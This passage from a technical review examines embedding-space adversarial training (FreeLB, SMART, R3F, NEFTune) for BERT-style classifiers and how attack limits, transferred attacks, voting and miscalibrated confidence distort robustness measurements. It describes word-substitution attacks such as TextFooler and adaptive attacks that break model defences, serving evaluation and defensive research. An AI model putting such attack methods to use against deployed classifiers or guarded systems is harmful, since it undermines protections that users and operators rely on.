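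An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would fine-tune the same model with and without FreeLB, using several radii and random seeds. They would then collect successful text edits against the ordinary model, have people remove those that change the correct label, and give the same edits to every model. For each edit that keeps the number of tokens the same, they would calculate

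$$q=\frac{\|X'-X\|}{\epsilon}$$

using the embedding table of the model under test. X and X′ are the grids for the original and edited text, and the ball contains the edit if q is at most 1.

If coverage explains FreeLB's robustness, its advantage over ordinary training should appear mostly on edits with q below 1. If FreeLB also reduces sensitivity outside the ball, the advantage should extend past q = 1 and shrink as q grows. If FreeLB makes the model better at language tasks in general, it should also help with insertions and misspellings that change the number of tokens, for which q is undefined. Edits that change more words tend to have a larger q and do more damage, so edits should be compared with others that change the same number of words.

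The researchers could also measure the loss at points along the straight line from X to X′, which leaves the ball after a fraction 1/q of its length. If the FreeLB model's loss stays low up to that point and then jumps, its robustness is confined to the ball. If the loss stays low all the way to X′, training has protected the model against an edit outside the ball. Finally, they should attack each FreeLB model directly, since an attacker could look for other substitutes that still work.

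## Why accuracy on ordinary text rises

Embedding-space adversarial training usually makes a model slightly more accurate on ordinary text. Training with random noise instead often raises accuracy about as much, which suggests that the adversary may not cause the gain. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the model has become harder to fool.

### The size of the gains

FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score on GLUE's test sets by 1.1 points and RoBERTa-large's by only 0.3, from 88.5 to 88.8. The table shows development-set scores for RoBERTa-large, with the smallest tasks first. The scores are correlations for CoLA and STS-B, a task of rating how similar two sentences are, and accuracy for the other tasks.

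| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 89.2 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 |

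The largest gains are on two small tasks, RTE and CoLA, where scores also vary most between runs. When Zhu and colleagues repeated ordinary fine-tuning five times, the standard deviation was 1.7 points on RTE and 1.3 on CoLA. FreeLB's gain on CoLA nearly disappeared on the test set, where the score of an ensemble of seven RoBERTa models rose only from 67.8 to 68.0. Averaging seven models may already remove much of the error that FreeLB would have removed. A single BERT-base model gained more on the test sets, 2.4 points on CoLA and 3.7 on RTE, though its accuracy on MRPC fell by 1.3 points.

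*SMART* reports beating FreeLB on MRPC too, but it compares its F1 score of 92.1 with FreeLB's accuracy of 91.4. SMART's accuracy was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

Another of its experiments varied the amount of training data for a single task, SNLI, using MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on several tasks at once. Adding SMART raised accuracy from 85.2% to 86.0% with about 5,500 examples, but only from 91.5% to 91.6% with all 549,000. This is what one would expect if the method mainly prevents overfitting.

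ALUM's gains are harder to attribute to overfitting on a small dataset, because they come from pre-training. BERT-base scored 84.5% on MNLI after a million ordinary pre-training steps and 85.0% after 1.6 million. With ALUM, which took about as long as the 1.6-million-step run, it scored 85.8%. Longer training therefore explains roughly two-fifths of the 1.3-point improvement. When Liu and colleagues pre-trained RoBERTa-large for another 100,000 steps, its MNLI accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.3% with ordinary training and to 90.9% with ALUM. Neither comparison includes a run with random noise, so the benefit could come from perturbing the embeddings in any direction.

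### The contrast with images

In image recognition, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Zhu and colleagues cite drops of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, two standard sets of photographs.

The contrast may arise partly because the perturbations of text are mild. When Li and colleagues gave FreeLB++ more than five ascent steps, its accuracy on ordinary text fell. Altinisik and colleagues found that training BERT on actual word substitutions also lowered its accuracy. They measured accuracy on the kind of review used in fine-tuning and on Yelp reviews of businesses.

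| Training | IMDB | IMDB model on Yelp | Snippets | Snippet model on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| PGD | 93.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| LDS | 93.2 | 92.1 | 86.5 | 81.8 |
| Word substitution | 92.6–92.7 | 89.2–90.0 | 83.6–84.6 | 80.4–83.6 |
| Back-translation | 93.4 | 91.5 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

Altinisik and colleagues suggest that some substitutions change a review's meaning, so the model trains on wrong labels. They conclude that embedding perturbation gives the best accuracy, but only PGD training improved all four scores. LDS, which penalises changed predictions, lowered the snippet model's accuracy on Yelp by more than five points.

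### Smoother predictions

*SMART* attributes its gains to smoothness. A model whose output changes little when a training example's embedding changes slightly is less able to fit the quirks of that example.

Altinisik and colleagues work through a tiny case, a model that predicts y as θx. If training penalises the change in the prediction when x shifts by a fixed amount δ, the best value of the parameter is

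$$\theta=\theta_0\,\frac{m}{m+\delta^2}$$

Here θ₀ is the best value without the penalty, and m is the average of x² over the training examples. The penalty therefore shrinks θ towards zero. Ridge regression, a standard way to prevent overfitting, does the same. If x² averages 1 and δ is 0.3, θ shrinks by about 8%. Random shifts whose squares average δ² would shrink it by the same amount, so adversarial shifts have no advantage over random ones in this model.

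Evidence from real models is mixed. Zhu and colleagues argue that the small loss increases in their 2,000-step test go with better accuracy, and on RTE they do. But on CoLA, the PGD model had a median loss increase 21 times that of the ordinary model and still scored higher (70.8 against 69.9). On MRPC, FreeLB cut the median increase by almost two-thirds, but its accuracy was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning (91.2% against 91.7%).

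Penalising sensitivity doesn't always reduce it. *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) added random noise to the embeddings of fine-tuned models. A smoothness penalty called JacHess helped the models keep their accuracy, but another penalty, Cross-Hölder, made no significant difference.

### More varied training examples

FreeLB trains on several perturbed copies of each text, which may also work like extra training data. Zhu and colleagues cite a theorem that a learning method whose output is unaffected by T transformations of the input can have a generalisation error up to √T times smaller. For FreeLB with two passes, the error would be at most 1.4 times smaller. The theorem applies only loosely, because FreeLB encourages stable outputs but doesn't guarantee them.

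FreeLB beat PGD, which trains on only one perturbed copy, by 1.4 points on CoLA, 0.7 on RTE and 0.1 on MNLI. Training on a variety of perturbed copies may therefore help a little, though these differences are within or close to the variation between runs.

### Keeping what pre-training taught

Ordinary fine-tuning can erase knowledge that the new task doesn't need. Aghajanyan and colleagues call this representational collapse. To measure it, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, froze it, and trained only a new linear layer for each of six other GLUE tasks. Models fine-tuned with SMART did better on these tasks than models fine-tuned the ordinary way, and models fine-tuned with random noise did better still.

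Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, found something similar for grammar. They hid one word at a time and compared each fine-tuned model's guesses with those of the original BERT. Models trained with 20 steps of PGD on their embeddings stayed closer to the original than ordinarily fine-tuned models on all four datasets, and they also kept more grammatical knowledge. On one test of whether a pronoun such as "himself" agrees with its noun, the original BERT scored 95.3%. It scored 65.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on AG News and 90.7% after adversarial fine-tuning.

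Yet accuracy on the tasks did not improve. With 20 steps, it was slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets, for example 93.7% against 94.3% on AG News. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the radius to maximise grammatical knowledge, so another radius might have given higher accuracy. Retaining more of what a model learned in pre-training is evidently not enough to raise accuracy on every task.

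They also found that ordinary fine-tuning lets a few influential words dominate a sentence's representation, and that adversarial training reduces this dominance. This could plausibly protect a model against an attacker who replaces those words, but measuring grammar doesn't test for that protection.

### Flatter minima, natural text and specialised neurons

Three other explanations have less support. One is that perturbation leads training to a flat minimum, a region where the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. This is plausible at least for the embedding table. If no token repeats in a text, shifting a token's embedding by δ has the same effect on the output as shifting its row in the table by δ, so FreeLB also trains the model to tolerate small changes in those parameters. But the papers on FreeLB, SMART and ALUM don't measure flatness.

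Liu and colleagues suggest that shifted embeddings stay closer to natural inputs than other perturbations do, which would make them useful extra training data. They also suspect that unlabelled data is important, though it can't be essential, because FreeLB improves accuracy using only labelled examples.

Altinisik and colleagues propose that adversarial training produces more specialised neurons. They fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, found the neurons most associated with each label, and listed the words that activated those neurons most. They then counted how many of the words had the expected label. Adding up the eight labels they report gives 33 of 71 words for ordinary BERT, 40 of 76 for LDS and 48 of 73 for PGD. But the results vary widely by label, and for past-tense verbs the matches fell from five of five words with ordinary BERT to none with either LDS or PGD.

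A second test used only the ten top-ranked neurons to predict the labels. Ordinary BERT scored 34.2%, PGD 35.3% and LDS 38.6%. Altinisik and colleagues see this as further support, but LDS, which scored highest, was less accurate than PGD on all four review tests. Neurons that specialise in parts of speech therefore don't explain which model classifies reviews best.

### R3F replaces the adversary with noise

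Aghajanyan and colleagues' R3F, which puts random noise in place of SMART's ascent step, minimises

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+z)\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\ \text{or}\ \mathcal{U}(-\sigma,\sigma)$$

Here x is the embedded text, KL_S is the same symmetrised divergence that SMART uses, and z is the noise, with σ = 0.00001.

The table shows median scores for RoBERTa-large, over five runs for FreeLB and ten for the others. "Improved ordinary" means training longer, with a standard correction to the Adam optimiser.

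| Training | MNLI | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 66.2 | 96.4 |
| Improved ordinary | 90.8 | 87.4 | 89.1 | 68.4 | 96.9 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 88.1 | 91.4 | 71.1 | 96.8 |
| R3F | 91.1 | 88.4 | 91.2 | 70.6 | 96.2 |

R3F and FreeLB perform about equally well, with each ahead on some tasks. A better-trained baseline removes half of R3F's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on CoLA and about two-thirds on MNLI and MRPC. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) left FreeLB and SMART out of its experiments, saying that R3F had outperformed both, but the evidence doesn't fully support that claim. Aghajanyan and colleagues compared their best of ten runs with FreeLB's published median, and on RTE even their best R3F run scored 88.5, below SMART's 92.0.

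The noise in R3F may be too small to be what raises accuracy. Suppose a model's log-odds change by 5 for each unit of distance in the steepest direction in embedding space. R3F's noise would typically change them by 0.00005, which moves a probability of 90% by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The resulting penalty would be negligible even for a model a hundred times as sensitive.

Aghajanyan and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1. If dropout switches off different units in the passes with and without noise, it will make their predictions differ far more than the noise could. R3F would then mainly train the model to give the same answer whichever units are missing. The same could be true of SMART's smoothness penalty, since its perturbations are also tiny.

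### NEFTune adds noise to chat models

In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used much larger noise and no penalty. They fine-tuned chat models on instructions and responses, adding fresh noise to the embeddings at each step. The noise is drawn the same way as FreeLB's random starting point, with a scale α in place of the radius. Its total size is about α/√3, or 2.9 for α = 5.

The models were tested on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred LLaMA-2-7B's answers.

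| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | NEFTune |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% |

Jain and colleagues also compared random noise (NEFTune) with adversarial perturbations (FreeLB), fine-tuning LLaMA-1-7B on Evol-Instruct and using ChatGPT as the judge. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 62.3%, FreeLB 63.5% and NEFTune 67.5%, even though they had tuned FreeLB's settings. This is only one model and one dataset, but here the improvement did not require adversarial perturbations.

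The win rates probably overstate the improvement. After training on Alpaca, NEFTune's answers averaged 1,062 characters, compared with 375 for the ordinary model, and AlpacaEval tends to favour long answers. But length doesn't explain the whole gain. In a test with LLaMA-1, forcing the ordinary model to write answers as long as NEFTune's raised its win rate from 32.4% to 38.6%, and asking it for long and comprehensive answers raised the rate to 48.0%. NEFTune reached 62.0%.

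In a small study, the researchers themselves compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred NEFTune 88 times and the ordinary model 30 times, with 22 draws. Excluding draws, NEFTune's win rate was 74.6%, compared with 92.8% when GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so NEFTune seems to change the way a model answers more than its knowledge.

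Jain and colleagues think noise reduces overfitting to the wording of the training responses. The NEFTune model had a higher loss on its own training data than the model trained without noise, and a slightly lower loss on another dataset. In 5,200 training texts, every perturbed embedding was still closest to its original token at the noise levels they used, so NEFTune's gains didn't come from showing the model substitute words.

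Later evidence fits the overfitting account. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) confirmed that NEFTune beats ordinary full fine-tuning on Alpaca. But LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, beat both without any noise, and adding NEFTune or similar methods to LoRA helped only slightly. A model that changes less during fine-tuning presumably overfits less, which leaves less for the noise to correct. Practitioners still combine the two, for example in *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026).

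### Matching FreeLB with rephrased sentences

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* replaced FreeLB with a consistency loss that uses real text and needs less compute. The task was to judge whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises, even when the conclusion sounds implausible, and to identify the relevant premises. The team wrote each argument in a simple and a complex form, such as "All A are B" and "If something is A, then it is B". The loss penalised the model for giving different predictions for the two forms.

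| Training | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.95% | 45.99 |
| Bias correction | 97.89% | 36.42 |
| Bias correction, squared-error consistency | 97.89% | 45.03 |
| Bias correction, squared-error consistency, FreeLB | 99.47% | 57.53 |
| Bias correction, KL consistency | 99.47% | 57.53 |

The differences are smaller than the ranking scores make them look. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 190 arguments, on which FreeLB would have reduced the number of wrong answers from four to one. The ranking score magnifies such differences because it also falls when plausibility affects a model's answers. A tie at one error each is weak evidence that the two methods are equivalent.

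The KL loss trains on rephrasings that a person could have written, so it also doesn't test the effect of random noise. If it does match FreeLB, the benefit may come from consistency between versions of a text, whether they differ in wording or in embeddings.

### What equal accuracy implies about robustness

If random noise raises accuracy as much as adversarial perturbations do, higher accuracy is not evidence that a model has learned to resist attacks. A GLUE gain from FreeLB could come from the same reduction in overfitting that noise provides. This supports the sceptics' explanation of the gain, at least for fine-tuning. But in Miyato and colleagues' experiments, random perturbations gave only part of the gain that adversarial ones did.

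It does not follow that noise and an adversary make a model equally robust. For a two-label task, let g be the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the N entries of the embedding grid. A small perturbation of size ε changes the log-odds by about

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|\ \text{in the worst direction},\qquad \frac{\epsilon\,\|g\|}{\sqrt{N}}\ \text{in a typical random direction}$$

For a 30-token text in RoBERTa-large, √N is about 175, so random noise is a much weaker test than an adversary of the same size. Penalising either change still reduces the length of g, and a heavier penalty can make up for the weaker test, which may be why the two can produce similar accuracy. The gradient changes direction farther from the text, and an adversary that takes several steps can follow it to weak points that random noise would almost never reach. Most word substitutions are far from the original text in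 embedding space.

The R3F and NEFTune papers don't report results under attacks that edit text, so they don't show how robust their models are to them. Results from other methods suggest that accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to robustness. In Li and colleagues' tests on AG News, FreeLB++ was far more accurate than FreeLB under TextFooler, although the two were almost equally accurate on ordinary articles. In the HotFlip experiments, training on harmful character changes protected the model much better than training on random ones.

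## How attack limits and test design change measured robustness

TextFooler's success rate against an ordinary BERT classifier depends heavily on the rules of the test. On IMDB reviews, it succeeded against undefended models in 88.8% of attempts in Li and colleagues' tests, 66.4% in Zhu, Gu and colleagues' tests, and only 13.9% under stricter checks on meaning. These differences are larger than the roughly 20-point reduction from FreeLB in Li and colleagues' tests.

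### Four limits on the attacker

Most attacks put no limit on the share of words they change, and some replace every word in a sentence if they have to. To compare defences on equal terms, Li and colleagues gave every attack the same four limits:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
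- The attack may consider at most 50 substitutes for each word. A longer list gives it more chances, but fewer of the words on it are real synonyms.
- It may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News article and 10% in an IMDB review. For texts of average length, that is about 13 and 20 words.
- It may query the model at most 50 times for each word in the text, which comes to 2,200 queries for an average article and 10,400 for an average review.

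The second and third limits were chosen by running five attacks on ordinary BERT and loosening one limit at a time. Accuracy fell as the list of substitutes grew, but by less with each addition, and it hardly changed beyond 50 substitutes, so this limit does little to weaken the attacks.

Accuracy also fell as the attacker changed more words, and here the limit on changes matters more. Li and colleagues justify the limit by arguing that heavy editing changes the meaning and that defences can't be expected to resist an attacker who may rewrite the whole text. The second reason is convenient for a benchmark, but a real attacker doesn't have to follow the limit.

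The query limit hardly affects TextFooler, which averaged 317 queries per article and 488 per review against ordinary BERT. It mainly hinders slower searches, such as genetic algorithms, which try many combinations of substitutes. Li and colleagues left these slower searches out of their main tests because they took too long and did poorly under the limit.

The number of queries an attack needs is also used as a separate measure of robustness. On IMDB, TextFooler needed more than twice as many queries against FreeLB++ as against ordinary BERT. Part of that increase occurs because more attacks fail, and a failed attack tries every word it can, while a successful one stops early.

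### Stricter checks on meaning

A similarity score of 0.84 doesn't guarantee that two sentences mean the same thing. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether TextFooler's edits to reviews had preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28, close to "not sure". One edit turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In half of the altered texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original.

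Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its checks. They raised the minimum similarity between a substitute and the original word from 0.5 to 0.9. The altered text also needed a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original text and had to pass the grammar checker. They set the two similarity thresholds by asking people which edits preserved the meaning, and the average rating rose to about 4, or "agree".

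The table shows the attack's percentage success rate against ordinary BERT. Each of the last three rows shows the rate without one of the strict checks.

| Checks | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| All strict checks | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| No word similarity check | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 |
| No sentence similarity check | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 |
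| No grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

The word check had by far the biggest effect on attack success, while the search algorithm mattered much less. On Rotten Tomatoes, a genetic algorithm succeeded 95.0% of the time with TextFooler's checks and 12.0% with the strict ones, compared with 91.1% and 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search. With the looser checks, the genetic algorithm needed about 3,200 queries per review, while the greedy search needed 77. Li and colleagues' formula would allow only about 1,000 queries for a 20-word review, so their limit would stop most of the genetic searches early, but it would lower the attacker's success rate by a few percentage points at most.

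These results do not show that BERT is robust. An edit to a classifier's input is feasible if it preserves the correct label, even if it changes the exact meaning. "Motorbike" ruins the sentence but doesn't make the review less favourable. Most of TextFooler's successful edits are feasible by that standard, since Jin and colleagues' judges kept the original label for 92% of its altered film reviews. Thresholds as strict as 0.9 and 0.98 presumably also reject many good substitutes.

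The loose checks do make defences harder to compare. If an attack replaces "riveting" with "baffling" and the model still predicts a positive review, the test counts the model as robust, although it has arguably missed a change of opinion. Embedding-space training makes a model less sensitive to changes in its input, so some of the model's measured robustness could come from missing changes in meaning like this one. Li and colleagues used only automatic checks, so their results can't rule this out.

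Strict checks on attacks can make a defence's benefit hard to detect. If an attack succeeds only 10.6% of the time, halving its success rate adds less than five percentage points to accuracy under attack. With 1,000 test texts, a difference of that size is not much larger than chance could produce.

### Text chosen to fool another model

Some experiments test the defended model only with transferred attacks, which are texts altered to fool a different model. To test InfoBERT against TextFooler, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each of two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They ran TextFooler against ordinary BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, saved the altered texts, and tested every other model on them.

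The table shows accuracy on the altered SNLI texts, in per cent.

| Training | BERT, on text made to fool BERT | BERT, on text made to fool RoBERTa | RoBERTa, on text made to fool RoBERTa | RoBERTa, on text made to fool BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 44.9 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| FreeLB | 46.6 | 50.5 | 41.2 | 60.4 |
| InfoBERT without FreeLB | 36.7 | 45.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 50.8 | 52.6 | 43.4 | 62.3 |

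FreeLB's apparent improvement of BERT's accuracy from 0.0% to 46.6% is at least partly due to how the test texts were chosen. TextFooler searched for texts that one particular ordinary BERT gets wrong, so that model scores zero. Another BERT, fine-tuned in the ordinary way from a different random seed, would have slightly different weaknesses and would get some of the texts right.

Call the attacked model A, the defended model D, and a second ordinary model A′. On the altered texts, the reported gain splits into two parts:

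$$\mathrm{acc}(D)-\mathrm{acc}(A)=\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(D)-\mathrm{acc}(A')}_{\text{effect of the defence}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(A')-\mathrm{acc}(A)}_{\text{effect of selection}}$$

If a second ordinary BERT got 40% right, for example, only 6.6 of the 46.6 points would come from FreeLB. Wang and colleagues did not report results for such a model. On the ANLI round where the attacked BERT-large scores zero, a second BERT-large scored 21.8%, which gives some idea of how large the selection effect can be.

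Texts made to fool the other kind of model (RoBERTa for BERT, and vice versa) avoid this problem because TextFooler did not select them against either model in the comparison. On these texts, FreeLB raised accuracy on SNLI by 5.6 points for BERT and 3.8 for RoBERTa. On MNLI, it raised accuracy by 7.0 and 2.2 points, compared with 60.0 and 24.6 on texts made to fool the same kind of model. InfoBERT without FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy by only 0.5 points on SNLI and 0.2 on MNLI, so selection could account for nearly all of its apparent 37-point gain.

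FreeLB probably provides some protection, because even its smaller gains are larger than its gains on ordinary text, which were about a point on SNLI. But using a different model protected better. Ordinary RoBERTa got 56.6% of the texts made to fool BERT right, ten points more than BERT with FreeLB. RoBERTa is a stronger model, but that can't explain why ordinary BERT beat RoBERTa with FreeLB on texts made to fool RoBERTa, by 44.9% to 41.2%. Both results also held on MNLI.

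Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar effect in tests that contain no altered text. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove the easy examples from four ordinary datasets, then tested all 18 on what remained. Every model did worse when a stronger model filtered the data, and scores fell most for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the filter. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. A test built around one model's mistakes is therefore a poor way to compare that model with others.

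### Defences that only hinder the search

Attacking the defended model directly removes the selection effect, but a direct attack can fail even when there are edits that would fool the model. For example, SAFER's voting hides the drops in confidence that guide TextFooler's search, so the search may miss those edits.

In the AG News experiments, SAFER combined its predictions for 100 altered copies of each text. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of the correct label from 90% to 60% on every copy. If SAFER averages the probabilities, the attacker sees a 30-point drop and knows that the edit helps. If SAFER takes a majority vote, all 100 predictions are still correct after the edit, so the attacker sees no change.

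Li and colleagues tested SAFER both ways, along with RanMASK, which hides random words in each copy of the input. The table shows accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack, where ordinary BERT had 19.1% accuracy.

| Defence | Averaged scores | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, hiding 5% of words | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, hiding 90% of words | 37.9% | 47.9% |

When RanMASK hid 5% of the words and averaged the scores of the masked copies, it was barely more robust than ordinary BERT. Switching from averaging to voting more than tripled its accuracy under attack. When RanMASK hid 90% of the words, voting added only ten points, presumably because the copies differ so much that they often disagree, and the split in the vote helps guide the attacker. Voting therefore helps most when the copies are nearly identical and masking itself adds the least robustness.

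Voting has some value, since a real attacker may also see only labels. But an attacker who can run the same model with averaged scores could find harmful edits that way and reuse them against the voting version. Li and colleagues recommend averaged scores for comparing defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) recounts that public leaderboards in earlier research on adversarial attacks went further and barred defences that relied on randomness or on steps without a gradient.

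A single model can hide its weaknesses too, simply by being overconfident. A classifier gives each label c a score l_c and turns the scores into probabilities with

$$p(c)=\frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,l_i/T}}$$

where the temperature T is normally 1. Suppose the correct label leads by 4, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. An edit that cuts the lead to 3 lowers the probability to 95.3%, and TextFooler registers the drop. If T is 0.1, the same edit moves the probability from 1 − 4×10⁻¹⁸ to 1 − 9×10⁻¹⁴, and at ordinary computer precision both appear as exactly 100%. The model's answers are the same at either temperature.

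Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, lowered the temperature of a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. This raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4% without changing any predictions on unattacked reviews. They then chose a new temperature that made the probabilities realistic again, ran TextFooler on the rescaled model, and fed the resulting texts to the low-temperature model. Its accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

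Training can cause the same illusion by accident. PGD training on embeddings gave 19.9% accuracy under TextFooler in its usual form. When Raina and colleagues rescaled every update to the model's parameters to a fixed length, PGD training produced an extremely overconfident model that scored 58.0%. After they corrected the temperature, it scored 17.7%. (FreeLB and PGD also divide a gradient by its length when they search for a perturbation, but that is a different step.)

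A transferred attack would not have exposed the problem. Another of their overconfident models kept 56.5% accuracy under direct attack and 52.5% on texts made to fool ordinary DeBERTa. After they corrected the temperature, its accuracy under direct attack fell to 18.4%.

Correcting the temperature did not reduce accuracy under attack for FreeLB and PGD in their usual form, so their gains were real, though they varied by dataset. With five ascent steps and a radius of 1, FreeLB raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 44.1% on AG News and from 17.8% to 19.5% on Rotten Tomatoes. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, accuracy fell from 5.8% to 4.9%. The same correction would help determine whether the high scores that Yang, Liu and He got from 30 epochs of training reflect robustness or overconfidence.

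### Sharing the attacker's synonym list

SAFER makes its altered copies by swapping in synonyms, so its results depend on whether its synonym list resembles the attacker's. In their main tests, Li and colleagues built the two lists from different sets of word vectors, but about 70% of the words on SAFER's list were still in the attacker's vocabulary. For those words, the attacker's list contained 73% of SAFER's synonyms.

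Giving SAFER the attacker's own synonym list raised its accuracy from about 32% to 46.6% under TextFooler and from 41.2% to 55.4% under TextBugger. Its accuracy on ordinary articles fell by half a point. Embedding-space methods such as FreeLB use no list, so this choice doesn't affect their scores, but it can change their rank. Under TextFooler, FreeLB tied with SAFER when SAFER used a separate list and trailed it by 15 points when SAFER used the attacker's.

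Li and colleagues argue that defenders can't know which synonyms an attacker will use, so comparisons should use separate synonym lists for the defense and the attack. This seems right when the attacker isn't limited to a known set of synonyms. The same reasoning applies to training on an attack's own outputs, which gives the defender even more information about the edits that attack will make.

### What an adaptive test would require

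An adaptive attack targets the defended model directly and takes account of how the defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences for chat models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Tests with fixed attacks can also rank defences wrongly. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), one defence let through 8.0% of fixed attacks and 16.3% of adaptive attacks, while another let through 7.0% of fixed attacks and 31.3% of adaptive attacks.

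A BERT classifier is easier to test properly than a chat model because each text has a correct label and researchers can count the changed words. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that limits on the size of changes were useful in image research because a robust model must resist small changes, though resisting them is not enough to make it robust, and because the limits let researchers compare methods. They call for more work on similarly well-defined problems.

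For a model trained with FreeLB or a similar method, an adaptive test should begin with a fresh search against the finished model. The tester should correct the temperature, then loosen the limits on queries and substitutes until accuracy stops falling. If accuracy is still falling at the loosest limits tested, the measured accuracy depends on those limits as well as on the model.

The test should also include attacks that don't follow the gradient at the original embeddings, because the training changes that gradient. That may be why PGD training helped against A2T but not against TextFooler in Altinisik and colleagues' IMDB tests. Misspellings and inserted words belong in the test too, since they usually fall outside the perturbation ball.

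Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it searches for harmful perturbations during training, and only against the kind of attack it searches over. FreeLB does search during training, but over changes to embeddings, so claims that it makes models robust to edited text need separate evidence.

Stronger attacks on paper are not always stronger in practice. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences of AI agents, found that its adaptive attack sometimes succeeded less often than a fixed one, especially against weak defences. Poor implementations of an attack can also make a model look robust, a problem that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) addresses by benchmarking the attacks themselves. It is therefore safer to run several attacks and count a text as safe only if the model survives them all:

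$$A_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(a)})=y_i\big]\;\le\;\min_a A_a$$

Here x_i^(a) is text i after attack a, the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and A_a is accuracy under attack a alone. If each of two attacks leaves 50 of 100 texts correctly classified, between 0 and 50 texts remain correctly classified under both.

Most papers report only the accuracy under each attack separately, but the lowest of these is an upper limit on accuracy against all the attacks combined. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly reports the most successful attack against each defence. In Li and colleagues' AG News results, the upper limit for FreeLB++ is 41.8%, its accuracy under BERT-Attack, compared with 51.5% under TextFooler. Using the lowest accuracy reduces FreeLB++'s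 lead over training on adversarial text from 13 points to 3.

Even a test like this can only show that a serious attempt to break the model failed, which doesn't prove that the model is robust.

### A checklist for robustness claims

- Check that the researchers attacked the defended model itself. If they reused text made to fool another model, disregard that model's own score and look for a second ordinary model to compare with.
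- Find the limits on changed words, substitutes, similarity and queries, and compare only scores that share them.
- See whether people checked that the edits preserve the correct label, as the builders of AdvGLUE did.
- Find out what the attacker could see. Be wary of large gains from voting, or from a model that is almost always 100% confident, unless the researchers corrected the temperature.
- Ask whether the defender trained on the attacker's synonyms or edits.
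- Go by the lowest accuracy across several attacks, and give little weight to a lead that another training run could reverse.

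## What AdvGLUE shows about these methods

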